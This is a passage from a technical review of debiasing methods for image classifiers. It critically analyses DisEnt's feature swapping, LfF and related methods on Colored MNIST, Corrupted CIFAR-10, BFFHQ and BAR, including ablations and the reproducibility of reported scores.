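The paper's numerical test compares each classifier's accuracy on ordinary vectors with its accuracy on swapped ones. Target accuracy is how often C_i predicts the correct class. Bias accuracy is how often C_b predicts the class that the bias attribute indicates, such as 0 for red. For swapped vectors, the correct answer for C_i comes from the image that supplied z_i, and the correct answer for C_b from the image that supplied z_b.

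| Dataset | C_i, original | C_i, swapped | C_b, original | C_b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08% | 71.40% | 98.07% | 94.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63% | 35.14% | 74.16% | 76.46% |
| BFFHQ | 57.40% | 58.40% | 49.00% | 51.60% |

On Colored MNIST, the swapped accuracies show that z_i carries the digit and z_b carries the colour, because the other vector in each case comes from an unrelated image. Lee, Kim and colleagues go further and conclude from the small changes in accuracy that the features are well separated and that C_i robustly uses z_i.

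A small change in accuracy after swapping is only weak evidence that C_i does not rely on z_b. A classifier that used only the colour in z_b would score 10% both before and after swapping on an unbiased test set, where digit and colour are independent. More generally, if z_i held only shape and z_b only colour, swapping would leave every combination as common as before, so the expected accuracy would stay the same no matter how much C_i relied on z_b.

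The fall from 76.08% to 71.40% is therefore evidence against complete separation. If the test set was unbiased, as in the paper's main experiments on these digits, at least one of the vectors contains both attributes. C_i must also use z_b to some extent, because otherwise swapping could not have changed its predictions. A more informative test would count how many predictions change after swapping, and how often they change to the class indicated by the new colour.

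On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the target accuracy hardly changed, but it was only about 35% before the swap. The features in z_i often failed to identify the object, so a swap could not lower the accuracy much.

### The BFFHQ result

A bias accuracy of 49.00% is about what guessing between the two gender values in BFFHQ would give, but whether C_b is guessing depends on the test set, which the table does not name. Elsewhere, Lee, Kim and colleagues test BFFHQ only on conflicting faces (young men and old women), and the numbers fit that choice. If the test set were balanced instead, half of it would be aligned, and a classifier trained on 99.5% aligned faces should get nearly all of that half right. An overall score of 49% would then mean that C_b almost never followed gender on the conflicting half, which is implausible for the classifier that should be biased.

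On conflicting faces, gender always indicates the wrong age. A classifier that used only gender would have a bias accuracy of 100%, and one that used only age would have 0%. C_b scored 49.00%, so it followed gender on about half the faces and gave the correct age on the other half. This means that the biased half of the network was not very biased, though z_b may still contain gender information. Lee, Park and colleagues later found a similar result for LfF, whose f_B classified 55.84% of conflicting faces correctly.

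The swapped accuracy of C_i is also hard to interpret on such a test set. About half of the swaps combine a young man's z_i with an old woman's z_b, or the reverse. Gender information in the new z_b should then raise accuracy because it indicates the correct age, while age information should lower accuracy because it indicates the wrong one. If z_b contains both, the two effects can cancel. The rise from 57.40% to 58.40% could therefore occur whether the separation is good or poor.

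### Testing for what should be absent

All these tests show which attributes the vectors contain. A researcher could test whether z_i lacks colour information by freezing E_i and training a new classifier to predict colour from z_i. On images whose digits and colours are independent, the classifier should score about 10% if z_i contains no colour information. Lee, Kim and colleagues do not report such a test. *Debiasify* (2024) includes one for another debiasing method, measuring how well a linear classifier can recover gender from the frozen features of networks trained on CelebA.

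The test matters because features can contain an attribute that the classifier does not use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows an extreme case using images that each join a target picture to a bias picture. Even when a network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, a simple classifier could recover the target from the network's features. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that language models pushed harder towards unbiased predictions encoded more bias in their internal features. Higher accuracy on unbiased data therefore does not prove that z_i contains less bias information.

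Target and bias features are probably hard to separate in faces. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined face features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. For each of age, gender and race, it selected the 100 most useful of the 512 numbers in the features, and the three selections overlapped heavily. CLIP had not been trained to separate these attributes, but the result suggests that age and gender do not separate on their own.

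Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measure the mixing more directly. They replace the target part of an image while keeping the bias part, then do the reverse, and record how far the network's output moves each time. With E_core and E_spu for the two movements, their score is the average over images of

E_core / (E_core + E_spu).

A score of 100% means that only the target affects the output. On pictures made by joining a CIFAR-10 photograph to an MNIST digit, a standard network's predictions scored 69.9%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation. To apply the same measure to z_i in DisEnt, one could recolour a digit, then replace it with a different digit in the original colour, and compare how far z_i moves each time.

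Chew and Wang trace the mixing to global average pooling, a layer that averages each feature over the whole image. Before this layer, the target and bias activated the same features but in different places. They replaced the average with a learned weighting of places, retrained it on a small balanced dataset, and raised the score to 95.2%. This remedy seems less suited to DisEnt's own benchmarks, because colour fills the strokes of the digit, and age and gender show across the face.

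### Later attempts

In their supplementary material, Lee, Kim and colleagues say that the gradient rule, the two losses and swapping guarantee the separation, but in discussing limitations they concede that complete disentanglement remains challenging. They blame the scarcity of conflicting images and the close connection between attributes such as age and gender. They suggest that full separation might need modules built for particular types of bias, which would give up one of DisEnt's main advantages.

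A direct remedy would be to penalise the information that the two vectors share. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) uses a network to estimate how much information the target features contain about the bias features, and trains the main encoder to reduce that estimate. But it also trains a classifier to recognise the bias, which requires bias labels that DisEnt doesn't have.

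SiH, the method of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, trains its decoder together with the encoders, so the two vectors must contain everything needed to rebuild the image. It also replaces W with (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is the biased classifier's probability for the correct label. With 1% conflicting images, SiH reached 80.03% on Colored MNIST, compared with 76.33% for DisEnt in the same study. When the researchers put W back, SiH fell to 74.22%, so the new weights explain the gain better than any improvement in separation does.

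Vandenhirtz and colleagues also compared two ways of making the bias visible. Swapping z_b between images, as DisEnt does, often changed the digit as well as the colour, which they attributed to target information left in z_b. Their alternative makes the smallest change to z_b that stops the biased classifier from predicting the original class. It kept the digit and usually changed the colour, though sometimes the image did not visibly change. They used SiH's encoders for both procedures, so the altered digits show the effect of swapping imperfectly separated features, but not how well DisEnt itself separates features. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they judged the separation too poor for either procedure to be useful.

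Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use information from outside the dataset in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. They note that a training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would be identical whether the task was to classify birds or backgrounds. It is therefore impossible to tell from such data alone which vector should hold which attribute. *ZIN* demonstrated the same difficulty with digits and colours.

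In their method, SupER, the user names the broader category that the classes belong to, such as "bird". CLIP then highlights the parts of each image that match this word, and training pushes one set of features to depend on those parts and the other set on the rest. SupER predicts with only the first set. Providing one word takes far less work than labelling the bias in every image, but it helps most when the bias lies outside the object. For BFFHQ, the natural word would be "face", which covers gender as well as age.

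## Swapping features to create new bias-conflicting examples

DisEnt swaps features because reweighting alone trains f_D repeatedly on the same few conflicting images. According to Lee, Kim and colleagues, the network can memorise these images without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. The 1% version of Colored MNIST, for example, has only about 49 conflicting images per digit. If most of the conflicting 0s are thick, f_D may fail on a thin 0 in an unusual colour.

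These bias-conflicting images lack diversity, which Lee, Kim and colleagues define as different valid forms of the target attribute within one class. For digits, this means thick, narrow, tilted and scribbled versions of the same number. The aligned images are diverse, but each shape appears in its digit's usual colour.

### Variety against repetition

To test whether diversity matters more than weight, Lee, Kim and colleagues varied the two separately. They drew bias-conflicting images from either the 5% dataset (2,449 images for the digits) or the 1% dataset (491), and put either 128 or 2 of them in each batch of 256. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

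| Source of conflicting images | Number per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dataset | 128 | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| 5% dataset | 2 | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| 1% dataset | 128 | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| 1% dataset | 2 | 49.91% | 23.98% |

The middle two rows matter most. Over 10,000 batches, a network that gets 128 conflicting digits per batch from the small pool trains on each about 2,600 times. A network that gets two per batch from the large pool trains on each about eight times, yet it was 11 points more accurate. On the photographs, the difference was under four points.

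How often conflicting images appear still matters. With the large pool, going from 2 to 128 conflicting images per batch added 6 points on the digits and 10 on the photographs, so variety works best together with a high weight. Because the experiment used only real images, it shows how much five times as many real conflicting images would help, but not whether recombined features are as good as real images.

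### The swap and its loss

DisEnt trains on L_dis alone for the first 10,000 steps. After that, it adds the following to each step:

1. Shuffle the bias features z_b among the images in the batch, so that most images receive the bias features of another image. Call the shuffled features z̃_b.
2. Join them to the target features to form z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b].
3. Train C_i to predict y, the label of the image that supplied z_i.
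4. Train C_b to predict ỹ, the label of the image that supplied z̃_b.

If z_i comes from a red 0 and z̃_b from a green 1, C_i should answer 0 and C_b should answer 1. The loss on the swapped pairs is

L_swap = W(z) CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_swap_b GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

and the total loss is

L_total = L_dis + λ_swap L_swap.

The constant λ_swap_b sets the strength of the bias term, and λ_swap sets the strength of swapping as a whole. Lee, Kim and colleagues set λ_swap to 1 for the two synthetic datasets and 0.1 for BFFHQ in the commands they published with their code.

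That difference affects how strongly C_i learns to ignore the bias features. In the original pairs of the 1% coloured digits, the colour in z_b agrees with the label 99% of the time, and in the swapped pairs only 10% of the time. With λ_swap = 1, and leaving W aside, the overall agreement is

(0.99 + 0.10) / 2 ≈ 55%.

On BFFHQ, gender agrees with the label in 99.5% of the original pairs and about half of the swapped ones. With λ_swap = 0.1, the agreement is

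(0.995 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1 = 95%.

Training therefore still pushes C_i strongly toward using the gender information in z_b. The weights W change both figures, but swapping is a much weaker correction on the faces than on the digits.

### One batch before and after shuffling

Take a batch of 256 coloured digits from ten equally common classes, with 1% conflicting images. It contains 2.56 conflicting images on average, or about three. After shuffling, the colour that accompanies a shape is equally likely to be the usual colour of any of the ten digits. Nine of the ten conflict with the shape, so the number of conflicting pairs is about

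256 × 0.9 ≈ 230.

Around 98% of the pairs combine two aligned images, so nearly all the new conflicting examples use shapes that previously appeared only in their usual colour.

With two classes, half of the shuffled pairs are bias-aligned by chance. On BFFHQ, where the batch size is 64 and 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting, about one real conflicting face appears in every three batches. Shuffling still produces about 32 conflicting pairs in each batch.

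### What swapping changes for the target encoder

The swapped pairs are new to the classifier C_i but not to the encoder E_i, which receives only the original images. If C_i made no use of the bias features z_b, its scores would be the same before and after the swap, and the first term of L_swap would equal the first term of L_dis. Swapping can therefore affect how E_i is trained only to the extent that C_i uses z_b.

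Suppose C_i uses z_b, and gives a red 0 a probability of 0.99 of being a 0 mainly because z_b indicates red. The gradient on the score for 0 has size 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so E_i learns almost nothing from the image. If z̃_b indicates green instead, the probability might drop to 0.01 and the gradient rise to 0.99. To reduce the loss, E_i now has to provide evidence for a 0 itself. If it does this by encoding shape, it can begin to learn from the varied shapes of the aligned images, but it could also lower the loss by encoding red.

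### The weight of a swapped pair

The weight in L_swap is W(z), not W(z_swap). Both the equation and the pseudocode in the conference paper calculate it from the original pair, before the swap. So when a red 0 receives green bias features, it becomes a bias-conflicting example but keeps the weight of a bias-aligned one.

In the earlier worked example, W was about 0.014 for an aligned image and 0.87 for a conflicting one. With these values, the 253 pairs in the batch whose shapes come from aligned images have a total weight of 3.6, and the two or three whose shapes come from conflicting images have a total weight of 2.2. If DisEnt recalculated W after the swap, C_b would give the label 0 a low probability because the color is green, and its loss would be large. Each of the 230 conflicting pairs would then have a weight of about 0.87, for a total of 200.

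Lee, Park and colleagues say the method emphasises the swapped examples along with the real conflicting ones. The published formula does this only when the target features come from a conflicting image. Swapping changes the colour paired with a shape, but not the shape's weight relative to other shapes. The diversity argument is that f_D should learn from the many shapes among the aligned images, but W limits this by giving each of those shapes little influence.

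The conflict is less severe when C_i relies on colour. If C_i and C_b are equally confident about an aligned image, W is 0.5, and the swapped pair has a substantial weight exactly when C_i needs correcting. The weight is small if C_b is much more confident than C_i, which GCE and the large λ_dis on Colored MNIST encourage. A small weight may even be useful if the separation is poor and z_i still contains colour.

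The second term of L_swap has no W, so every pair counts equally in training C_b. Since z_i comes from an unrelated image, C_b has to ignore it and rely on z̃_b. This should make C_b more dependent on colour, which would increase its loss on real conflicting images and so raise their weights. Part of the benefit of swapping may therefore come from a more biased C_b and not from greater diversity. Training with each term alone would show how much each contributes.

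### Removing one part at a time

Lee, Kim and colleagues added the parts one at a time to test how much each contributed. The table combines results from the conference paper and another version that includes BAR.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.09% | 25.82% | 56.87% | 35.32% |
| Separate encoders, no swapping | 74.03% | 27.73% | 59.40% | 51.79% |
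| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 61.27% | 49.97% |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73% | 36.49% | 63.87% | 52.31% |

A table in the conference paper mistakenly lists the full method's score on Corrupted CIFAR-10 as 52.31%, while the paper's main results give 36.49%. In the other version, 52.31% is the score on BAR, so the number was probably left in when the authors removed the BAR column. The error makes delayed swapping appear to add 24.6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10, when the real gain is 8.8.

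Delayed swapping also added 7.7 points on Colored MNIST and 4.5 on BFFHQ, but only 0.5 on BAR, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement on Colored MNIST and BAR came from the separate encoders and the reweighting that trains them, while most of the improvement on Corrupted CIFAR-10 came from swapping. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, DisEnt scored higher than LfF with swapping and lower without it.

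The published commands reduce the learning rate during training for DisEnt but not for the standard network, which could explain some of the gap between the first and last rows.

### Why swapping starts late

Early in training, the features are too mixed for a swap to produce a sensible example. If z_b still contains shape as well as colour, joining the target features of a red 0 to the bias features of a green 1 gives C_i the shapes of both digits with the label 0. C_b receives the same combined features with the label 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare such pairs to noisy examples.

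They also write that swapping from the beginning makes the results worse. Compared with no swapping, early swapping worsened results on Colored MNIST and BAR by less than two points each. It improved results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, although delayed swapping improved them more. The evidence supports a delay on all four datasets, but it doesn't show that early swapping is generally harmful.

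Swapping starts after 10,000 steps on every dataset, which is about 47 passes through Colored MNIST and 33 through BFFHQ. The method doesn't check whether the features have separated by then. Waiting also means that the network spends those passes training on the same few conflicting images that swapping was meant to keep it from memorising. The other settings vary between datasets. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, λ_dis and λ_swap_b are 5 when 1% or 2% of the images conflict but 1 when 0.5% or 5% do. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, and a user with a new dataset would have little guidance in choosing the values.

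### Swapping the bias in the image

*BiaSwap*, which shares several authors with the DisEnt paper, generates new images instead of recombining features. It first trains a biased classifier with GCE and gives each training image the score

|correct − confidence|,

where "correct" is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "confidence" is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. An aligned image that it classifies correctly with 0.99 confidence scores 0.01. A conflicting image that it classifies wrongly with the same confidence scores 0.99. BiaSwap treats images with above-average scores as conflicting.

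An image-translation network then combines the content of a supposedly aligned image with the style of a supposedly conflicting one. A second network compares patches of the result with patches of the image that supplied the style. BiaSwap samples these patches mostly from the regions that the biased classifier relies on, so that the translation changes the bias attribute and keeps everything else the same. In one example, the translation turns a young woman into a young man but keeps her sunglasses and smile.

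Results depend on what a method changes in the image. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, a method that replaced the style of the whole image scored 40.79%, compared with 48.76% for standard training and 83.74% for BiaSwap.

BiaSwap trains its final classifier on the original and generated images with unweighted cross-entropy, so every image counts equally, including the aligned ones. On the same digits, it reached 98.45% accuracy on aligned test images, compared with 62.33% for LfF. DisEnt risks the same loss of accuracy on aligned images because it gives them low weights.

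Image generation has its own difficulties. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, BiaSwap divided the images into aligned and conflicting groups with a precision of 60.70%, averaged over the two groups. Because 99% of the data are aligned, nearly all the images it called aligned must have been, which means only about a fifth of those it called conflicting really were. Many translations would then replace one aligned style with another. The BiaSwap paper also acknowledges problems with complex biases and small training sets. However, a person can look at the generated images and see whether the bias has changed, which is an advantage over DisEnt.

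### Mixing images without a generator

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, avoid both image generation and separated features. They build on mixup, a common technique that averages two images pixel by pixel. SelecMix chooses pairs that contradict the bias, which are either images with the same label but different bias features, such as a red 0 and a green 0, or images with different labels but similar bias features, such as a red 0 and a red 7. Every such pair contains at least one conflicting image. If x_k is the partner selected for image x_i, the new example is

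x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_k, with λ ≤ 0.5,

and it takes the label of x_k. Since most images are aligned, x_i usually is too, and x_k is likely to be the conflicting one. The result is a conflicting image with some of an aligned image blended in.

To find the pairs without using bias labels, SelecMix trains an auxiliary network to place images with the same class label close together. This network learns the easy attribute first, so the distances between its outputs mainly reflect the bias. A factor similar to p^q in GCE gives more weight to pairs that are already close, which keeps the network biased.

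SelecMix can only mix conflicting images that are in the batch. A batch of 256 with ten classes and 1% conflicting images has about a 23% chance of containing at least one conflicting 0. Even with perfect selection, only about 58 of the 256 mixed images would be based on a conflicting one, while DisEnt's shuffle produces 230 conflicting pairs. Those 58 would also reuse the shapes of two or three images, and the aligned images would contribute only faintly.

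SelecMix did better than DisEnt in the experiments of Hwang and colleagues, although by the argument from diversity it should do worse. On BFFHQ, SelecMix reached 71.60% and DisEnt 61.60%. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, SelecMix reached 83.55% and DisEnt 80.20%. They attribute the larger gap on BFFHQ to DisEnt's need for separated features, which are easier to obtain for digits than for faces. A few real conflicting images with modest variation may help more than many varied pairs of poorly separated features, especially if those pairs also have low weights.

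Ordinary mixup with random pairs lowered accuracy from 50.51% to 46.19% on the same digits and from 56.20% to 52.80% on BFFHQ, so mixing by itself does not explain SelecMix's results. Most random pairs are two aligned images, and each colour in the mixture still predicts its share of the mixed label.

*Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* applies mixing to small datasets, such as a set of 3,000 coloured digits of which only 30 are bias-conflicting. It treats the 5% or 10% of images in each batch with the highest W as bias-conflicting and takes a weighted average of them with other images of the same class. The presumed bias-conflicting image gets 90% of the weight for digits and 50% for photographs.

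Unlike DisEnt, this method recalculates W for each hybrid image. The weight falls if the aligned image dominates the hybrid, because the biased network then classifies it easily, and stays high if the conflicting image dominates. The recalculation also limits the harm from selecting aligned images as conflicting by mistake. In a batch of 256 digits, the method selects about 13 images as conflicting, but if 1% of the data conflict, only about three of the 256 actually do.

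On a tenth of one Corrupted CIFAR-10 set, with 5% conflicting images, the hybrid method was 10.39 points more accurate than standard training and 8.07 points more accurate than DisEnt. DisEnt therefore gained only 2.3 points over standard training, which suggests that swapping features does little when there are too few images to learn the features well. However, some of the hybrid method's lead may come from an extra training step. On photographs, it first trains its network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and the paper describes this step only for the hybrid method.

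## Results on benchmarks with severe bias

In their original papers, LfF and DisEnt beat standard training on every benchmark. Other researchers have since rerun both methods, and on some datasets one method's score varies more between papers than the two methods' scores differ from each other.

### The original LfF results

Nam and colleagues ran each method three times, and the table gives the means and standard deviations. They used a small fully connected network for Colored MNIST, a ResNet-20 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-18 for CelebA and BAR. The rows for the two synthetic datasets show unbiased accuracy with 0.5% conflicting images, the most severe setting. The CelebA rows show conflicting accuracy with gender as the bias.

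| Dataset | Standard training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 35.34 ± 0.13% | 63.39 ± 1.97% | 59.67 ± 2.73% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 1 | 17.93 ± 0.66% | 31.66 ± 1.18% | 29.26 ± 0.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 2 | 17.37 ± 0.31% | 34.11 ± 2.39% | 34.25 ± 0.74% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 52.52 ± 0.19% | 81.24 ± 1.38% | 83.40 ± 0.67% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 33.75 ± 0.28% | 45.48 ± 4.33% | 50.24 ± 0.68% |
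| BAR | 51.85 ± 5.92% | 62.98 ± 2.76% | – |

These gains are large, but LfF still falls well short of training on unbiased data, which gave 96.41% accuracy on the digits and 80.00% on the first set of photographs. LfF therefore recovered 46% of the accuracy lost to the bias on the digits and 22% on those photographs. With 1% conflicting images, it recovered 51% and 33%.

LfF beat Group DRO on the digits even though Group DRO was given the true colour of every image. The small size of the groups may explain this. Ten digits and ten colours make a hundred groups, and the conflicting images, about 300 in total, are spread over 90 of them, so each of these has only three or four. A network can lower the loss of such a group by memorising its images. In CelebA, where the smallest hair-colour group has 1,387 images, Group DRO did slightly better than LfF on the conflicting photographs.

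Knowing the type of bias did not guarantee success either. HEX assumes that the bias is in texture, as it is with image damage, but it scored 15.39% on the first set of photographs, below standard training.

### The original DisEnt results

Lee, Kim and colleagues also ran each method three times. The next table shows unbiased accuracy on the synthetic datasets with 1% conflicting images, and conflicting accuracy on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images.

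| Dataset | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.09 ± 2.88% | 61.89 ± 4.97% | 81.73 ± 2.34% | 87.40 ± 0.78% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.82 ± 0.33% | 33.07 ± 0.77% | 36.49 ± 1.79% | 25.72 ± 0.20% |
| BFFHQ | 56.87 ± 2.69% | 62.20 ± 1.00% | 63.87 ± 0.31% | 59.46 ± 0.64% |

DisEnt led LfF by 20 points on the digits, but only by 3.4 on the photographs and 1.7 on the faces. The face dataset, BFFHQ, has about 500 bias-conflicting test images, so a lead of 1.7 points means DisEnt classified about eight more of them correctly.

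ReBias did best on the digits, where its assumption about colour and texture was correct, but on the photographs it did no better than standard training. When Lee, Park and colleagues repeated the digit comparison, they used a convolutional network for ReBias and a fully connected one for the other methods, so part of ReBias's lead there may come from the network. Differences in networks also affect comparisons between papers.

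### Four scores for LfF on the same benchmark

LfF's 61.89% on the digits is 12 points below the 74.01% that Nam and colleagues reported at the same severity. A later paper by Lee, Park and colleagues reports higher scores, and so does *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022), which introduced PGD, a method that draws training images with a probability proportional to the size of their gradient in a biased network. The scores below are for Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images.

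| Source | Network | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Fully connected | 50.34% | 74.01% | – |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Fully connected | 52.09% | 61.89% | 81.73% |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | Fully connected | 51.14% | 76.81% | 79.99% |
| *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* | Convolutional | 79.13% | 96.88% | 96.87% |

The convolutional network probably explains much of the difference in the last row, because standard training with it scored higher than LfF did with any of the fully connected networks. That paper's training settings also include colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours. This directly weakens the link between colour and digit, so using it relies on knowledge of the bias.

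With this set-up, LfF and DisEnt tied at 1% conflicting images, but at 0.5% DisEnt scored 94.56% and LfF 91.35%. This fits the argument that DisEnt's extra variety matters most when conflicting images are very scarce. But scores this high make it hard to tell good methods apart on this benchmark. The PGD paper cites earlier criticism by Shrestha and colleagues that Colored MNIST is too simple for judging such methods.

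*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) had already reported 98.86% on digits coloured by LfF's procedure, with no conflicting images in the training set. Nam and colleagues' network reached only 96.41% on unbiased digits, so the lead over LfF's 63.39% probably comes from a stronger network as well as a better method.

The two lower scores from Lee and co-authors are harder to reconcile. Both papers used the same copy of the dataset, with 491 conflicting images, and a fully connected network with three hidden layers. Between the papers, the scores for standard training differed by one point and those for DisEnt by less than two, but those for LfF differed by 15. Neither the data nor the type of network can explain such a large difference in only one method.

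A likely cause of the difference is when the researchers measured accuracy. Lee, Park and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy. Do and colleagues found that LfF's accuracy on conflicting digits rises and then falls, so LfF should gain more from this choice than a method whose accuracy levels off. LfF's accuracy also varied by almost five points between runs in both papers, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

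The original score came from a different copy of the dataset, which had about 600 conflicting images, and from training with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01. The extra conflicting images could matter, since LfF depends heavily on them. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* reports that LfF overfitted the few conflicting images in a much smaller set of coloured digits.

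In a comparison by Do and colleagues, LfF beat both DisEnt and SelecMix on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The 20-point lead in the DisEnt paper is therefore a poor estimate of how much DisEnt improves on LfF.

The results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 are more consistent when the set-up stays the same. Lee, Kim and colleagues reran LfF on Nam and colleagues' first set and got 41.54%, compared with the original 41.37%. The PGD paper, using Lee, Kim and colleagues' settings and their own mix of image corruptions, reports 33.33% for LfF and 36.35% for DisEnt, almost exactly the scores in the DisEnt paper. DisEnt's lead of about three points is reproducible under those settings, but Do and colleagues' result shows that it does not hold under all settings.

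### Faces and actions

Lee, Park and colleagues ran both methods five times on BFFHQ with different numbers of conflicting images. The table shows conflicting accuracy.

| Conflicting training images | Standard training | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (96 images) | 55.64 ± 0.44% | 65.19 ± 3.23% | 62.08 ± 3.89% |
| 1% (192) | 60.96 ± 1.00% | 69.24 ± 2.07% | 66.00 ± 1.33% |
| 2% (384) | 69.00 ± 0.50% | 73.08 ± 2.70% | 69.92 ± 2.72% |
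| 5% (960) | 82.88 ± 0.49% | 79.80 ± 1.09% | 80.68 ± 0.25% |

At 0.5%, LfF outperformed DisEnt, the reverse of the order in the DisEnt paper. The standard deviations are as large as the difference, so neither order is convincing. But LfF also led by about three points at 1% and 2%, which suggests that feature swapping adds little on faces. Swapping has a low weight in DisEnt's settings for BFFHQ, and age and gender are hard to separate.

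With 5% conflicting faces, both methods did worse than standard training on those faces, the images that reweighting should help. Standard training improved by 27 points as the number of conflicting faces rose from 96 to 960, while LfF improved by only 15. One explanation is that f_B also learns more about age from the additional conflicting faces, which makes its errors less informative. A test with BiasEnsemble supports this: removing most conflicting faces from f_B's training data raised both methods' accuracy to about 85%, above standard training.

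On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, the PGD paper reports unbiased accuracy of 77.77% for standard training, 82.13% for LfF and 82.77% for DisEnt. It describes gender as the class and age as the bias, which reverses the usual task and is probably a mistake in the description. Even if standard training classified every aligned face correctly, it would still need 55.5% accuracy on conflicting faces to score 77.77% overall, and that is close to what other papers report for predicting age.

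BAR provides the weakest evidence for either method. Its original training set has no conflicting images, as Lee, Park and colleagues note, so LfF may have given more weight to images in which the place was hard to recognise. The results of standard training also varied greatly in the original experiment, with a standard deviation of 17 points on climbing.

In later experiments on BAR, LfF and DisEnt did little or no better than standard training. In the PGD paper, standard training scored 63.15%, LfF 64.41% and DisEnt 64.70%, with standard deviations of one to two points. Lee, Park and colleagues made a version of BAR with 14 conflicting training images, on which standard training scored 70.55%, LfF 70.16% and DisEnt 70.33%. The original 11-point improvement therefore seems to depend on a weak baseline.

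### Accuracy lost on aligned images

A reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper noticed that f_D did poorly on aligned images, with only about 60% accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and asked whether this was a trade-off for doing well on conflicting ones. This can be answered approximately by calculating aligned accuracy from the published scores. Aligned accuracy is 10U − 9C with ten classes and 2U − C with two, where U is unbiased accuracy and C is conflicting accuracy. The table applies these formulas to Nam and colleagues' results, with 1% conflicting images for the synthetic datasets.

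| Dataset | Aligned, standard | Aligned, LfF | Conflicting, standard | Conflicting, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.9% | 72.4% | 44.8% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, set 1 | 99.0% | 57.8% | 14.2% | 39.6% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 88.0% | 87.2% | 52.5% | 81.2% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 90.3% | 86.9% | 33.8% | 45.5% |

The loss of accuracy on bias-aligned examples is very large on the synthetic datasets and small on CelebA. With ten classes, unbiased accuracy reflects little of this loss, since a drop of 27.5 points on the aligned digits lowers unbiased accuracy by less than three points. But on new data with the same bias as the training set, LfF would score about 72%, compared with 99% for standard training.

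The authors replied that this was not a true trade-off. They argued that standard training does well on aligned images partly because it uses the spurious cue, and that LfF loses accuracy only because it stops using that cue. They added that LfF performed similarly on aligned and conflicting images, as a model that had learned the target should.

They are right that 99.9% is the wrong comparison for a classifier that should ignore colour. On the digits, the two accuracies are also close, at 72.4% and 74.2%. But a network of the same kind trained on unbiased data reached 96.41%, so ignoring colour does not by itself reduce accuracy to 72%. The 24-point gap comes from giving aligned images low weights and learning shape mainly from a few hundred conflicting ones.

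The claim that LfF performs similarly on aligned and conflicting images does not hold on Corrupted CIFAR-10. When 1% of images were conflicting, its accuracy was 18 points higher on aligned images than on conflicting ones. When 0.5% were conflicting, the gap was about 30 points (59% and 29%). LfF therefore lost much of its accuracy on aligned images while still relying on the type of image damage.

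*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* also found that LfF had high accuracy on conflicting images and low accuracy on aligned ones, both for digits with coloured strokes and for digits with coloured backgrounds. It concludes that LfF overemphasises the conflicting images. BiaSwap's much higher aligned accuracy on coloured digits suggests that a debiasing method does not have to lose this much accuracy on aligned images, though a model that still uses colour can also score high on them.

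On CelebA, LfF's effect on average accuracy depends on how the test weights the groups. The table above gives every combination of hair colour and gender the same weight. On the natural mix of photographs, results collected in the PGD paper show that average accuracy fell from 94.9% with standard training to 85.1% with LfF, while worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 77.2%. DPR, the resampling method of Han and colleagues, reached 88.9% on the worst group with an average of 90.7%, so much of LfF's loss in average accuracy was avoidable.

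The available figures suggest that DisEnt loses almost no accuracy on aligned samples in BFFHQ. Han and colleagues list 82.77% unbiased and 66.00% conflicting accuracy, which implies an aligned accuracy of 99.5%. However, this estimate combines separate experiments, because only the unbiased score comes from the PGD paper.

### Choosing a model without bias labels

Lee, Park and colleagues report each run's best accuracy on an unbiased test set. Users could not find the point in training where that accuracy peaks without a set of images in which someone had already balanced the bias.

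Selecting the best of many measurements also inflates the score. If accuracy fluctuates around a constant level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 50 independent measurements will be about 4.5 points above that level on average. Successive measurements of a real network are not independent, which reduces this effect, but choosing the peak inflates the score further when accuracy steadily rises and then falls, as LfF's does on the digits.

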